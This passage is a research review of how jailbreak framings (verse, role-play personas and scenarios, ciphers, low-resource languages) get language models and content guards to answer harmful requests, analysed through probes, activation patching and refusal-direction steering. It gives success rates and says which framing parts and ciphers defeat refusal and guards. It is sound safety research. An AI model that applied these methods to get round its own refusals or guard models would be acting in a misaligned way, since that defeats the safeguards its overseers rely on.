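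To test whether verse moves harmful requests away from the refusal direction, a study could take pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless, and write each in prose and in verse. The verse would keep the content words of the prose, including the explicit ones, and the prose would need neutral text added to match the poem's length. All four versions should end with the same words, since the last token can strongly affect the measurement of harm.

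The harmless poems are essential. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways verse might get a harmful request answered. In this example, the model refuses when its refusal signal exceeds 2, and in prose both signals are 4 for the harmful request and 0 for the harmless one.

| What verse does | Harm signal at end of request (harmful, harmless) | Refusal signal at start of response (harmful, harmless) |
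|---|---|---|
| Hides the harm | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Breaks the link to refusal | 4, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Lowers refusal for every poem | 4, 0 | 1, −3 |

The refusal signal for the harmful poem is 1 in every row, so that measurement alone can't identify the cause. The harm signal at the end of the request distinguishes the first row from the other two, and the refusal signal for the harmless poem distinguishes those two from each other. In the last row, the refusal signal is still the full 4 points higher for the harmful poem than for the harmless one, because verse lowers both by 3. This resembles the simple sum that could explain the results on grammar. A study that reported only the difference between harmful and harmless poems would miss this drop, and the refusal signal would appear intact even though the model was answering harmful requests.

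The directions would have to be calculated from other topics, and from verse as well as prose, because a direction fitted only to prose might miss harm in a poem. Both precautions have precedents. *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) describes training probes on pairs in which a language model rewrites a refusable request in the style of a harmless one, and a harmless request in the style of a refusable one, which stops the probe from relying on style. *Which Words a Model Fears* excludes the prompts and words being tested when calculating each direction.

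The next step is activation patching. Take a request that the model refuses in prose and answers in verse, with activations $x_{\text{prose}}$ and $x_{\text{verse}}$ at the last token of the request. If $\hat{v}$ is the harmfulness direction, replace only the component along it:

$$x' = x_{\text{verse}} + \big(\hat{v}^{\top}x_{\text{prose}} - \hat{v}^{\top}x_{\text{verse}}\big)\,\hat{v}$$

If verse weakens the harm signal, this should bring refusal back. If the signal is already as strong in the poem as in the prose, the term in brackets is close to zero and the model should keep answering. Replacing the whole activation could also copy the refusal across, as in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

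If refusal isn't restored, the team could have found the wrong direction, so the experiment also needs a control that replaces the harm component of the harmful prose request with that of its harmless partner. If the model still refuses, the component doesn't drive refusal even in prose, and the result for the poem means little. Patching the refusal component at the response-start position would check whether the model can still refuse a poem, but this should work under both accounts, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

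Adding a second set of prompts with milder wording, again in both prose and verse, would separate the effect of vocabulary from the effect of verse. The model may well refuse nearly all the explicit poems. The tests of word choice in Qwen3-14B suggest this, and if they are right, most of the apparent effect of poetry comes from leaving out certain words.

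## Do role-play and fiction hide the harm or disconnect it from refusal?

Chowdhury and colleagues made the measurement for role-play that is missing for verse. They took readings both at the request and at the start of the answer, and compared harmful requests with matched harmless ones in the same framing. Role-play is also easier to interpret than poetry in one respect, because a role-play framing can surround the request without changing its wording, whereas a poem replaces many of the request's words, often including the explicit ones. If the model stops refusing when the wording is unchanged, milder vocabulary in the request can't be the reason.

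### Matched requests in four framings

The team used 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, two public test sets. They hand-wrote a harmless counterpart for each, keeping the topic, grammatical form and kind of output requested. They put both versions into four framings: an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence task, a security exercise and a historical case study. The models were Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3-14B, which date from 2024 and 2025 and are much smaller than today's leading systems.

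The models refused between 41 and 99 per cent of the plain harmful requests, depending on the model and test set. Inside the framings, they refused between 0 and 10 per cent on average. The drop was largest for Qwen3-14B, which refused 517 of the 520 AdvBench requests when they were plain and none of them in any framing.

Each framing has three parts. The persona gives the model a role and an assignment, the scenario introduces the request as part of a situation, and the closing instructions set out the task, the rules and the form of the answer. The team tested all eight combinations on 257 AdvBench pairs and 200 HarmBench pairs. The table shows average percentages across the first three models. "Other" includes safe discussion and off-topic text.

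| Parts included | Harmful answer | Refusal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 78.0 | 8.1 |
| Persona | 17.7 | 73.3 | 9.0 |
| Scenario | 19.3 | 64.0 | 16.7 |
| Closing instructions | 26.4 | 64.6 | 9.0 |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5 | 23.6 | 25.8 |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9 | 40.3 | 8.8 |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| All three | 80.2 | 4.4 | 15.4 |

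Each part of the framing has little effect alone. The full framing produces harmful answers 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 36 per cent if the separate effects added up. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the effect of each part depends on the others. That is true of the model's behaviour, but inside the model each part could lower a refusal signal by the same amount whether or not the others are present. Suppose a plain request has a signal of 4, the model refuses when the signal is above 2, and each part lowers it by 1.2. One part would leave the signal at 2.8, so the model would still refuse, but two would lower it to 1.6 and the model would answer.

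If this explanation is right, adding a third part should have little further effect, and another of the study's findings fits this. Averaged over all four models, the scenario and the closing instructions together raised harmful answers by 35 points more than the sum of their separate effects when the persona was absent, but by 9 points less than that sum when it was present. Both figures depend on an automatic judge that marked 9,302 of 58,496 responses as uncertain, so in the worst case the sign of either figure could be wrong.

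A model can stop refusing without giving harmful help. Combining a persona with a scenario and combining a scenario with closing instructions both leave a refusal rate of about 24 per cent, but the rate of harmful answers is 15 percentage points higher with the second combination.

### Harmfulness retention and refusal transfer

For the internal measurements, the team kept only the pairs whose harmful request the model refuses when it is plain. They split these into requests that lost their refusal inside the framing and requests that kept it. For each group, they subtracted the average activation of the harmless partners from the average activation of the harmful requests, once over all the tokens of the request and once over the response-start tokens. Let $r$ be this contrast without the framing and $\delta$ the contrast inside it. The score is

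$$\rho(\delta \mid r) = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

apart from a tiny constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero. A score of 1 means that the contrast is as strong along its original direction as it was without the framing, and a score of 0 means that nothing is left along that direction. Chowdhury and colleagues call the score at the request harmfulness retention and the score at the response start refusal transfer. The table gives both for AdvBench, averaged over the framings and the last quarter of the layers.

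| Model | Retention, refusal lost | Retention, refusal kept | Transfer, refusal lost | Transfer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | – | 0.07 | – |

Qwen3-14B has no scores for kept refusals because it kept none. On HarmBench, the other three models show the same pattern with somewhat higher scores. Retention was 0.79 to 0.85 where refusal was lost. Transfer was 0.17 to 0.25 where refusal was lost and 0.35 to 0.40 where it was kept.

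A low score can mean that the contrast has become shorter, changed direction, or both. In Llama, the contrast at the response start is 0.29 times as long inside the framing as outside it, and its cosine with the original is 0.47. Multiplying the two gives the score of 0.14. At the request, the length ratio is 0.99 and the cosine is 0.81. Shortening is a more consistent sign of lost refusal than a change in direction. In all 20 combinations of model, test set and framing that included both lost and kept refusals, the contrast shrank more where refusal was lost, while the cosine was lower in only 13.

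Some groups of still-refused requests are very small. In the academic framing, Llama still refused only 4 AdvBench requests and Gemma refused none. The team therefore repeated the comparison without the smallest groups and with one reference contrast for both, and the gap in transfer remained. A similar separation between the two positions appears in Llama-3.1 70B and with role-play prompts written by other models.

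### How well the scores fit a disconnection

The retention columns are the best evidence here for the disconnection account. If framed requests succeeded because the model no longer represented the harm, retention should be lower for the requests it answers than for those it refuses. It is slightly lower in Llama, slightly higher in Qwen2.5 and clearly higher in Gemma. Differences in the contrast at the request therefore don't explain which framed requests the models still refuse.

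However, a high retention score doesn't establish that the model still recognises the harm. The framing leaves the request's words unchanged, and a model has to represent their meaning to answer the request. The words that distinguish a harmful request from its partner will therefore produce different activations in any framing. Averaging over hundreds of pairs doesn't remove this difference, because harmful requests share vocabulary as well as harm. The choice of layers makes this worse, because the last layers mostly predict the next token, which within the request is just its next word. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid giving either contrast a definite meaning.

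The model's architecture also makes high retention more likely. A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so closing instructions placed after the request can't change any activation within it and can affect refusal only at later tokens. The persona and the scenario come before the request and could change how the model processes it, so high retention is more informative for them.

The transfer scores have a similar problem. Late layers at the response start largely reflect what the model is about to generate. When it is about to answer both the harmful request and its harmless partner, the two activations should be alike, so a small contrast partly reflects the fact that it answers both. More surprisingly, transfer is only 0.26 to 0.30 on AdvBench even where the model still refuses. Most of the contrast disappears whether or not refusal holds, and transfer is a further 15 to 21 points lower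 where it fails.

The contrast could also shrink because of a change in the harmless requests. When Llama received these requests with the scenario and closing instructions of the security exercise, the judge labelled 31 per cent of its answers as harmful, perhaps because the framing pulled them towards attack-related content. The paper's evidence can't establish whether the answers really drifted or the judge mislabelled them. If they did drift, the framing may have made the harmless requests look more like the harmful ones. Reporting the average projection for each set of requests, instead of only the difference, would show whether this happened.

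In the runs that produced these scores, the plain prompts for Llama and Qwen included a system message telling the model to be a helpful assistant, and the framed prompts didn't, so the measured change combines the framing with the loss of that message. This flaw matters less than it might, because Gemma shows the same pattern. Its chat template doesn't accept system messages, so its two conditions match. The experiment on the eight combinations also kept the system message constant.

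### Restoring the refusals

If refusal depends on the lost contrast, adding it back should restore refusal. The first test, called repair, added a multiple of $r - \delta$ to the response-start activations of framed harmful requests. At the best layer and strength, Llama refused every request in every framing on both test sets, while refusal rates ranged from 76 to 100 per cent in Gemma and from 71 to 100 per cent in Qwen2.5. Qwen3's results were less consistent. On AdvBench, its refusal rate rose by 99 percentage points in the security exercise but by only 0.2 points in the military framing.

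These are best cases, because the team computed the contrasts on the same requests it tested and chose the layer and strength based on the results. The team therefore calls the tests exploratory.

Repair is also weaker evidence about role-play than its name suggests. Because $\delta$ is short, $r - \delta$ points in almost the same direction as $r$. With Llama's late-layer figures, the cosine between them is about 0.96 (the layers where repair worked best may differ somewhat). $r$ is the average for refused harmful requests minus the average for mostly accepted harmless ones, measured at the start of the response, and this is the usual way to compute a refusal direction. Adding a refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests too, so repair should work whether or not the model had recognised the harm.

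Later experiments computed the edits on one set of requests and tested them on another. The team calculated the average difference in activations between prompts with and without one part of the framing, then used it to shift the activations at the start of the response towards the version without that part. With no persona present, removing the scenario's effect lowered the rate of harmful answers by 13 points (Qwen3) to 72 points (Gemma). Removing the effect of the closing instructions lowered it by 11 to 35 points.

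The same edits also made the models refuse harmless requests. Steering against the scenario raised these refusals by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. Refusals of harmful requests rose less in Gemma, by 74.6 points, so the edit seems to have made the model refuse more requests of both kinds without making refusal depend on harm again. Some of these added refusals of harmless requests may be due to the strength of the edits. Subtracting the average difference once would cancel the scenario's average effect, but the team subtracted it twice in Llama and four times in Gemma.

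The edit's effect on usefulness is harder to assess. Before the edit, the judge found 82 per cent of Gemma's answers to harmless requests in the military framing repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and only 9 per cent useful. After the edit at layer 21, Gemma refused all of those requests, but 43 per cent of its replies also offered useful help.

A narrower edit in Llama was much more selective. For each request, the team replaced the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 with their outputs from the same request without the scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56 points on 258 held-out pairs, while refusals of harmless requests changed by at most 0.4 points. Replacing the outputs of random groups of heads didn't have this effect. The selectivity is partly built into the method, because the replacement outputs come from runs in which the model was more likely to refuse harmful requests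 and almost never refused harmless ones. Even so, three heads out of more than a thousand account for much of the scenario's effect.

The team also investigated how such components influence the answer. The closing instructions acted partly through the MLP in layer 10 and partly through three heads in layer 12. Holding those heads at their original values didn't change the MLP's effect, which suggests that the MLP doesn't work by changing them. Results for other possible routes weren't clearly different from their controls. "Safety relay" therefore describes a pattern in the measurements whose mechanism is still unknown.

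All these edits were made at the start of the response, where both accounts predict that an intervention can restore refusal. Strengthening the harm signal at the request itself would better distinguish the two accounts.

### Steering with a persona

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) changed the model's persona directly instead of using a role-play prompt. They computed a direction for a "compliant" persona and added it at layer 20 in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On 313 harmful requests, Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4 to 1.6 per cent and Qwen's from 69.0 to 31.9 per cent.

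Zhong and Li then removed the persona direction at different layers while the steering was still on. In Llama, removing it at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8 per cent, compared with 85.9 per cent at layer 22 and 49.8 per cent at layer 24. Removing it at layer 18 had no effect, nor did removing a random direction at layer 22. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 did not restore refusal, but adding it at layers 22 and 24 brought it back to 65.5 per cent. Zhong and Li conclude that the model's earlier layers compute whether to refuse and that the persona then controls whether late layers express the refusal.

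These layer numbers mostly follow from the set-up. The team injected the persona at layer 20, so removing it there cancels the injection, and removing it at layer 18 comes too early to affect it. One would expect the decline from layer 20 to layer 24 if later removal gives the injected signal more time to influence other activations. The experiment shows that a strong push in late layers can override an existing refusal signal, so a disconnection is possible in principle, but it doesn't show that role-play prompts act this way. In the same Llama model, the heads and MLP that Chowdhury and colleagues selected for the scenario and closing instructions were in layers 10 to 15, well before layer 20.

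The label "persona" also overstates what the direction captures. The team computed it by contrasting system messages telling the model to answer every question fully with messages telling it to refuse, withhold and deflect, which is close to a contrast between answering and refusing. Its cosine with the refusal direction is only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so the two aren't opposites, though both values are far from what random directions gave. Steering also often degraded Llama's answers instead of making them helpful. Fifty-six per cent were neither refusals nor harmful, and these were typically incoherent or off-topic.

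*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) computes the direction that a real role-play prompt adds to a harmful request, called the persona direction. Strengthening the refusal direction alone left an attack success rate of 38 per cent, and removing the persona direction alone left 79.5 per cent. Doing both lowered the rate to 17.5 per cent, which suggests that the prompt does something besides lowering refusal. But the paper found this need for both edits in models that carry forward a running summary of the text instead of relying on attention. In those models, the persona direction points partly against refusal (a cosine of −0.30 in the main example). It was aligned with refusal in the ordinary transformers the paper tested, so the result may not carry over to the models in the other studies.

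*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) studied models deliberately fine-tuned to have an "evil" character. Successful jailbreaks that matched this character produced strong activation along an evil persona direction, while plain malicious requests that failed stayed near the baseline. However, the paper measured these activations during the responses, and only the successful cases contained harmful text. The difference could therefore reflect that text as much as the persona that led the model to write it.

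### Scenario directions and the refusal score

Peng, Deng and colleagues (forthcoming, 2027), in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, measured the refusal signal itself. They compared plain and framed versions of 200 harmful requests in Llama-3.1 8B and computed one direction for each of twelve framings, using the last token of the user's message at layer 27. They then added each direction at the same strength to 50 plain requests and read a refusal score from a probe on the last layer.

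The average refusal score without steering was 9.4. Steering with the direction for a fictional play lowered it to −2.4, and steering with the one for nested stories lowered it to 3.7. The directions for a fictional committee and a multilingual answer left it at 9.4. A fictional setting can therefore correspond to a direction that strongly lowers the refusal score, but not every one does.

The experiment had no random direction for comparison, but the two framings that changed almost nothing are a partial control, since they show that a push of this size doesn't lower the score in every direction. Three other limits matter more. The paper lists only framings whose directions lowered the score, so we can't tell from it how common such directions are. Each direction was applied at a fixed strength, regardless of how far the real framing moves the activations. And a framed prompt often ends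 with different words from the plain request, so a direction computed at the last token may partly encode the ending.

Peng and colleagues describe the result as a suppression of refusal behaviour, but this experiment measured only the internal score and didn't generate answers. It also didn't measure how the model represents harm, so the score could have dropped either because the framing hid the harm or because it disconnected the harm from refusal.

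### How the model represents the user

A role-play prompt can also change who seems to be asking. *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) studied this in Llama 2 13B, mainly with harmful requests that a language model had reworded to look less suspicious. The researchers built steering directions for user traits such as altruism and selfishness. Without steering, the model answered or began to answer 39 per cent of the requests. Subtracting the "selfish" direction at layer 13 raised this to 52 per cent. Steering directly against refusal, with a direction computed in the same way, had a much weaker effect.

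Describing the user in words worked less well. Of the favourable descriptions, only "curious" clearly raised the response rate, and descriptions in general made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests too. The team suspects that the model treats users' self-praise as unreliable.

The team then tested whether the steering changed how the model interpreted the request. They used Patchscopes, which copies activations from one prompt into a second prompt, where the model is asked to describe them. After they subtracted the selfish direction, the model gave the requests innocent explanations. For instance, it described a request for misinformation as material for a thought experiment. The team also compared the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as descriptions of the user's motives. "Good" was more probable relative to "bad" when they subtracted the selfish direction than when they added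 it.

This is the most direct evidence in the persona studies that context can change the model's judgement, which neither a pure disconnection nor a failure to understand the request would predict. But the team added or subtracted the trait at the same layer from which they copied the activations, so a description of those activations could partly reflect the added or subtracted trait rather than a new reading of the request. The same steering on the neutral phrase "They are likely to" also produced kinder or more sinister continuations, even though there was no harmful request to reinterpret. A better test would use activations from a prompt that describes the user in ordinary words, in cases where that description changes the model's decision.

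### When the reasoning names the risk

*Knowing-but-Doing*, a role-play study by Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) cited by Chowdhury and colleagues, observed models giving harmful answers even when the reasoning they wrote out beforehand acknowledged the safety risks. The study analyses this as moral disengagement, a term from psychology for the ways people excuse themselves from their own moral standards. OpenAI's o1 models behaved similarly when requests were phrased in the past tense.

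At first sight this shows that harm is disconnected from refusal, since the model stated the risk and complied anyway. One advantage of a written statement over a reading of activations is that researchers do not have to decide in advance which direction represents harm, a choice they may get wrong. A sentence saying that the request could be dangerous also shows that the model had this information in a form it could put into words.

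But the model writes the sentence after reading the whole framing and perhaps producing several paragraphs of reasoning, so the sentence can't show what the model represented at the last token of the request. It could also have little to do with the decision, because models learn from text in which safety remarks are common and may simply reproduce that pattern. In role-play, the remark may also belong to the character, as when a fictional expert warns colleagues before explaining something. A model can also represent a risk without mentioning it, so a missing remark doesn't show that the model missed the risk.

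Written reasoning also differs from activations because it becomes part of the input. Once the model has written that a request is dangerous, that sentence can influence every later token, giving the model a second chance to refuse. Reasoning helped very little when Chowdhury and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B. The model gave harmful answers to 91 per cent of the framed AdvBench requests with reasoning switched on, compared with 97 per cent when it answered immediately. The contrast at the start of the response, measured before the reasoning began, was again much weaker than the contrast at the request. The team judged only the final answers, so it is unclear how often the model mentioned the risk in its reasoning.

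Combining the two kinds of evidence would make each more convincing. Researchers could group the harmful answers by whether the model's reasoning mentions the risk, then compare the harm signal at the end of the request between the groups. If the signal is stronger when the reasoning mentions the risk, the measured direction probably reflects something the model can also express. Researchers could also delete the sentence that mentions the risk and let the model continue, to test whether that sentence affects the answer.

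### When fiction changes what is being asked

Refusing a harmful request isn't always right when the request is for fiction, although the experiments so far treat it as right in any setting. A murderer's confession in a novel needs menace and motive, but it may contain nothing that would help anyone commit a murder. Models can be too cautious with such requests. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested models on characters across the moral spectrum and found that they play good characters competently but do consistently worse with villains, especially deceitful, manipulative or selfish ones. The paper attributes this to a conflict with safety training and calls for training methods that distinguish harmful content from fictional villainy.

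A lower refusal rate inside a story might therefore reflect a sensible distinction. A third possible explanation for a weak refusal signal is that the model represents the subject as dangerous, and its link from harm to refusal works, but it classifies this particular request as acceptable because of the framing. The measurements would look exactly like those from a disconnection, with a strong contrast at the request and a weak one at the start of the response.

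In most of the role-play cases, such a judgement would be wrong. Under the judge's instructions, an answer counted as harmful only if it gave concrete help towards a harmful aim, even if it was written as fiction or in the third person. By that standard, 80 per cent of the answers in the full framings were harmful. However, the groups used for the internal measurements include every request that was no longer refused, even if the answer was harmless.

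One experiment suggests that the judgement matters. In Llama, the team varied a single instruction in the security-exercise prompt, asking the model either to explain how to carry out an activity or to analyse it. In a sample of 32 requests, the model refused every one when the prompt asked for an explanation. When the prompt asked for an analysis, the model gave harmful answers to between 53 and 81 per cent, depending on the wording. So the rest of the framing hadn't disabled refusal, but the model often gave the same kind of help when the prompt called it analysis.

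That fits a mistaken judgement about harm better than a broken link between harm and refusal, though a partly weakened link could produce the same result if open requests for instructions start with a stronger refusal signal. The internal evidence is inconclusive too. Copying the outputs of the three scenario heads from the "carry out" prompts into the "analyse" prompts reduced harmful answers by 44 to 59 points. But copying them between two differently worded requests for analysis also lowered the rate by 12.5 points in one case and raised it by 25 in another. The heads respond to wording, and the team couldn't show that they track the difference between doing and analysing.

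Researchers could help separate the two explanations by asking the model, inside the same framing, whether answering the request would give someone real help in causing harm, with neutral letters standing for yes and no. If the model chooses yes but still gives the harmful answer, its judgement is intact, but it has failed to act on it. If it chooses no inside the framing but yes for the plain request, the framing has changed its judgement.

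## Can encoding or another language keep a model from recognising harm at all?

A role-play framing can leave every word of a request in place. An encoding replaces the words with characters that the model may be unable to connect to any meaning, and a language that was rare in its training data can have a similar effect. These are therefore the rewordings most likely to hide harm from a model. There are three possibilities:

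| Case | Harm signal at end of request | Harm signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Never decoded | Absent | Absent |
| Decoded while answering | Absent | Present |
| Decoded early but not acted on | Present | Present |

The recognition-failure account covers the first two rows, and the disconnection account covers the last. A chat model that doesn't decode a request does little harm, because it can't usefully help with a task it hasn't understood. The same failure matters more in a content guard, because the chat model behind it may be able to understand requests that the guard can't.

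### Text the model can't read

*Trojan-Speak* (2026) provides the clearest evidence for the first case. The team trained a probe to detect harm in plain text, then applied it to encoded text in two versions of a model, one that couldn't read the encoding and one fine-tuned to read it. The probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a harmful text above a harmless one, was between 0.27 and 0.46 in models that couldn't read the encoding and between 0.97 and 0.99 in models that could. The probe therefore detected harm only when the model could decode the text, and the model represented decoded harm and plainly worded harm similarly enough for the same probe to detect both.

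The paper describes the lower figures as chance, but guessing would give 0.5. At 0.27, the probe scored the harmless text above the harmful text 73 per cent of the time, so it was probably responding to some surface difference between the two sets. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, also found that probes built for the original models work on fine-tuned models that have learned a cipher. However, their probes read whole conversations, so some of the signal may come from the replies.

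Encoding can make a model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four chat models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. Mistral 7B couldn't decode one encoding at all and refused every request written in it. Llama-3.1 8B could decode a different encoding but refused 99 per cent of both the harmful and the harmless requests. In plain text, it refused 92 per cent of the harmful requests and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. A test that used only harmful requests would rate both models as very safe, even though their refusals no longer depended on harm.

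The encoded requests came in a template that mentioned the encoding. When Zhang and colleagues put plain text in the same template, they found that the template, not the changed characters, caused two of the four models to stop distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

### What a content guard represents

*Unread or Unenforced?* tested whether content guards fail to recognise harm or recognise it but fail to act. It studied two guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, using 100 harmful prompts, 100 harmless ones on matching topics and 19 encodings. For each guard, it trained 64 probes on the plain prompts, covering 32 layers at two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt. It then applied these probes unchanged to the encoded prompts. A probe trained on encoded text would be less informative, because it could learn any difference between harmful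 and harmless prompts that survives the encoding, even if the guard had decoded nothing.

The study reports the best of the 64 probes for each encoding. The best probe can score well by chance, so the team compared it with the best result after shuffling the harmful and harmless labels. By this test, the probes found harm in 17 encodings for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard. But the models the guards were built from could decode only 7 and 5 of the encodings, respectively, so most of these results were probably false positives. Three further controls removed most of them.

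| Control, added in turn | Encodings left, Llama Guard 3 | Encodings left, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all labels | 17 | 12 |
| Shuffle only among prompts of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Require a higher score than on undecodable text | 4 | 4 |
| Test on prompts the probe hasn't seen | 3 | 4 |

Length matters because the harmful prompts were longer on average (86 characters against 74), and they usually stay longer when encoded. The last control matters because a probe can learn to recognise particular prompts. Training it on half the plain prompts and testing it on encoded versions of the other half lowered the highest AUC from 0.985 to 0.845.

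Llama Guard blocked none of 100 harmful prompts written in one cipher, and an early probe result wrongly suggested that it represented the harm in 77 of them. Its base model couldn't decode the cipher at all, and the probe scored only slightly higher on these prompts than on other undecodable text.

A further check of the guards' verdicts removed one more encoding for WildGuard, leaving three for each guard. The main finding concerns one that changes the text only superficially. In that encoding, the paper reports that Llama Guard represented the harm but didn't block the prompt in 8.1 cases per 100, and WildGuard in 6.8. (Without the last control in the table, the figures were 17 and 23.)

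These two figures should be compared with the number expected from false alarms alone. The paper compares them with zero, noting that their ranges exclude it. A prompt counts as "represented" if it scores above 75 per cent of the harmless prompts in the same encoding, so a quarter of harmless prompts also pass. Llama Guard let 17 harmful prompts through and WildGuard let 29 through, so false alarms would produce about 4.3 and 7.3 cases even if the guards had recognised the harm in none of them. WildGuard's 6.8 is therefore no evidence that it recognised harm and failed to flag it. Llama Guard's 8.1 is higher than expected, but only by about four prompts, and its range across different splits of the prompts ran from 2 to 16.

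These figures may even support the recognition-failure account. Across the surviving encodings, the probe flagged between 63 and 79 per cent of all the harmful prompts, but it flagged only about 48 per cent of the harmful prompts that Llama Guard missed and 23 per cent of those that WildGuard missed. The harm signal seems to have been weaker in the missed prompts, though there were few of them.

Neither guard blocked more than 2 per cent of harmful prompts in any true cipher. The paper leaves the cause open because the guards might store the content in a form that these probes can't detect. But for the many ciphers that the base models can't decode, the most likely explanation is that the guards never decoded the request.

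### Recognition that arrives during the answer

A guard model classifies a prompt after reading it once, but a chat model goes on to write an answer and can recognise harm from the words it has already written. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave the model a request for weapon-making instructions that obscured the weapon's name, so the model had to assemble the name from parts.

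The team used attribution graphs, which estimate how features inside the model, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, contribute to each token it writes. With the plain request, features for the weapon and the word "make" together activated features for making that weapon. Those in turn activated features for harmful requests, which led to a refusal.

With the obscured request, the model worked out the parts of the name separately. Each part influenced the output, but the model never combined them into an internal representation of the weapon, so it could not recognise the harm before writing the name.

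The model didn't immediately refuse after writing the name either. The two most relevant features for harmful requests or refusal reached only about 30 and 10 per cent of their levels for the plain request. When the model then began its answer by restating the task, the features for making the weapon reached about 80 per cent of their earlier levels, but the probability that it would stop and refuse there was only about 5 per cent. It gave some information and refused at the start of the next sentence.

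Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model had not connected the weapon's name with the request for instructions when the name first appeared. To test this, they strengthened a feature that represents making the weapon, setting it at that token to ten times its later level. This activated features for harmful requests and could make the model refuse immediately. Strengthening features for the weapon in general did not make refusal the most likely outcome at any level the team tried.

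The model therefore recognised the harm in stages, representing the weapon first and the request to make it slightly later. It then kept answering for the rest of that sentence, even though it already represented the request. The team attributes this to pressure to finish the sentence consistently and grammatically.

This detailed account covers only one prompt in one model, and the team's method doesn't explain why the refusal features stayed weak after the name appeared. But it shows that the amount of harm researchers detect can depend on when they measure it. A probe would probably find little harm at the end of this request and much more a few words into the answer. Low readings for requests hidden in code could have the same cause. A model that reasons before answering could assemble the name in its reasoning and recognise the harm before the answer begins.

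Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary follow-up in which the request obscured the weapon's name less thoroughly. This time the model recognised the weapon before answering, and it seemed to refuse more often than when the name was written plainly. It also refused a harmless question about detecting the weapon when the name was obscured in this way, although it answered the same question in plain words. Features for the weapon fed almost directly into those for harmful requests, with little influence from the verb. A model can therefore decode a word early without taking account of what the user wants done with it. The unusual spelling may resemble jailbreaks the model had learned to refuse, but Anthropic found no direct evidence for this.

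### One refusal direction across languages

A model usually understands at least part of a request in another language, so it may partly recognise the harm. For *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages. Llama-3.1 8B answered 1.9 per cent of 572 harmful prompts in English, 29.2 per cent in Korean and 82.9 per cent in Yoruba.

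The team extracted a refusal direction for each language using the method of Arditi and colleagues. Ablating a direction extracted from German, Chinese or Thai raised compliance to about 90 per cent or more in almost every language. Adding a refusal direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages. In Yoruba, however, adding the English direction in Gemma 2 9B lowered compliance only from 58 to 28 per cent.

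The refusal directions from different languages were also roughly parallel. However, before computing these directions, the team had removed harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse. The result therefore shows that refusals in different languages share a direction, but not what happens inside the model when it answers a harmful prompt.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested three more languages in Qwen2.5 14B. The refusal direction from Belarusian, in which the model answered 25 per cent of harmful prompts, transferred well to other languages. The directions from Bashkir and Tajik, in which it answered 88 and 92 per cent, had no reliable effect even in their own languages. This would be expected whether or not the model recognised the harm, because the directions were computed from averages over prompts that it rarely refused,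 and those averages contain little refusal.

### Is the harm signal weaker in other languages?

If languages share a refusal direction, something else must explain why models refuse less in some of them. Wang and colleagues propose that the models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly outside English. Their measure is the silhouette score. If $a$ is a prompt's average distance to others in its own group and $b$ its average distance to the other group, the score is

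$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and a higher average means better separation. In Llama-3.1 8B, it was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba. But Llama answered only 3.5 per cent of harmful prompts in German, so it refused almost everything in the language with the poorer separation and very little in the one with the better separation. The paper suggests that Yoruba's score is high because its harmful prompts form a compact group. If so, the score is a poor measure of the separation that the explanation requires.

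Another problem is that the team measured separation at the layer and tokens where it had extracted the refusal direction, so poor separation there could be a sign of weak refusal rather than its cause. The team acknowledges that its analysis concerns a stage after harm recognition.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that models still represent harm in languages where they often fail to refuse. Across three models, refusal of harmful prompts fell from 87.9 per cent in ten languages with plenty of training data (high-resource) to 43.9 per cent in six with very little (low-resource). A harmfulness direction computed from the high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource ones, mostly with an AUC above 0.85. However, harmful prompts in the low-resource languages scored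 lower on this direction overall, and adding more of it restored many refusals.

Scores can fall while the AUC stays high, because the AUC depends only on how the prompts rank. If another language lowers the scores of harmful and harmless prompts equally, the ranking is unchanged, but the harmful prompts may fall below the level at which the model refuses.

The high AUC is weaker evidence of recognition than it appears. The harmful and harmless prompts came from separate datasets and weren't matched by topic, so a direction could separate them by subject matter alone. Aziz and colleagues also report test scores that raise doubts about how much the models understood. On a multiple-choice knowledge test in four of the six languages, the models scored between 23 and 35 per cent before any intervention, while guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent.

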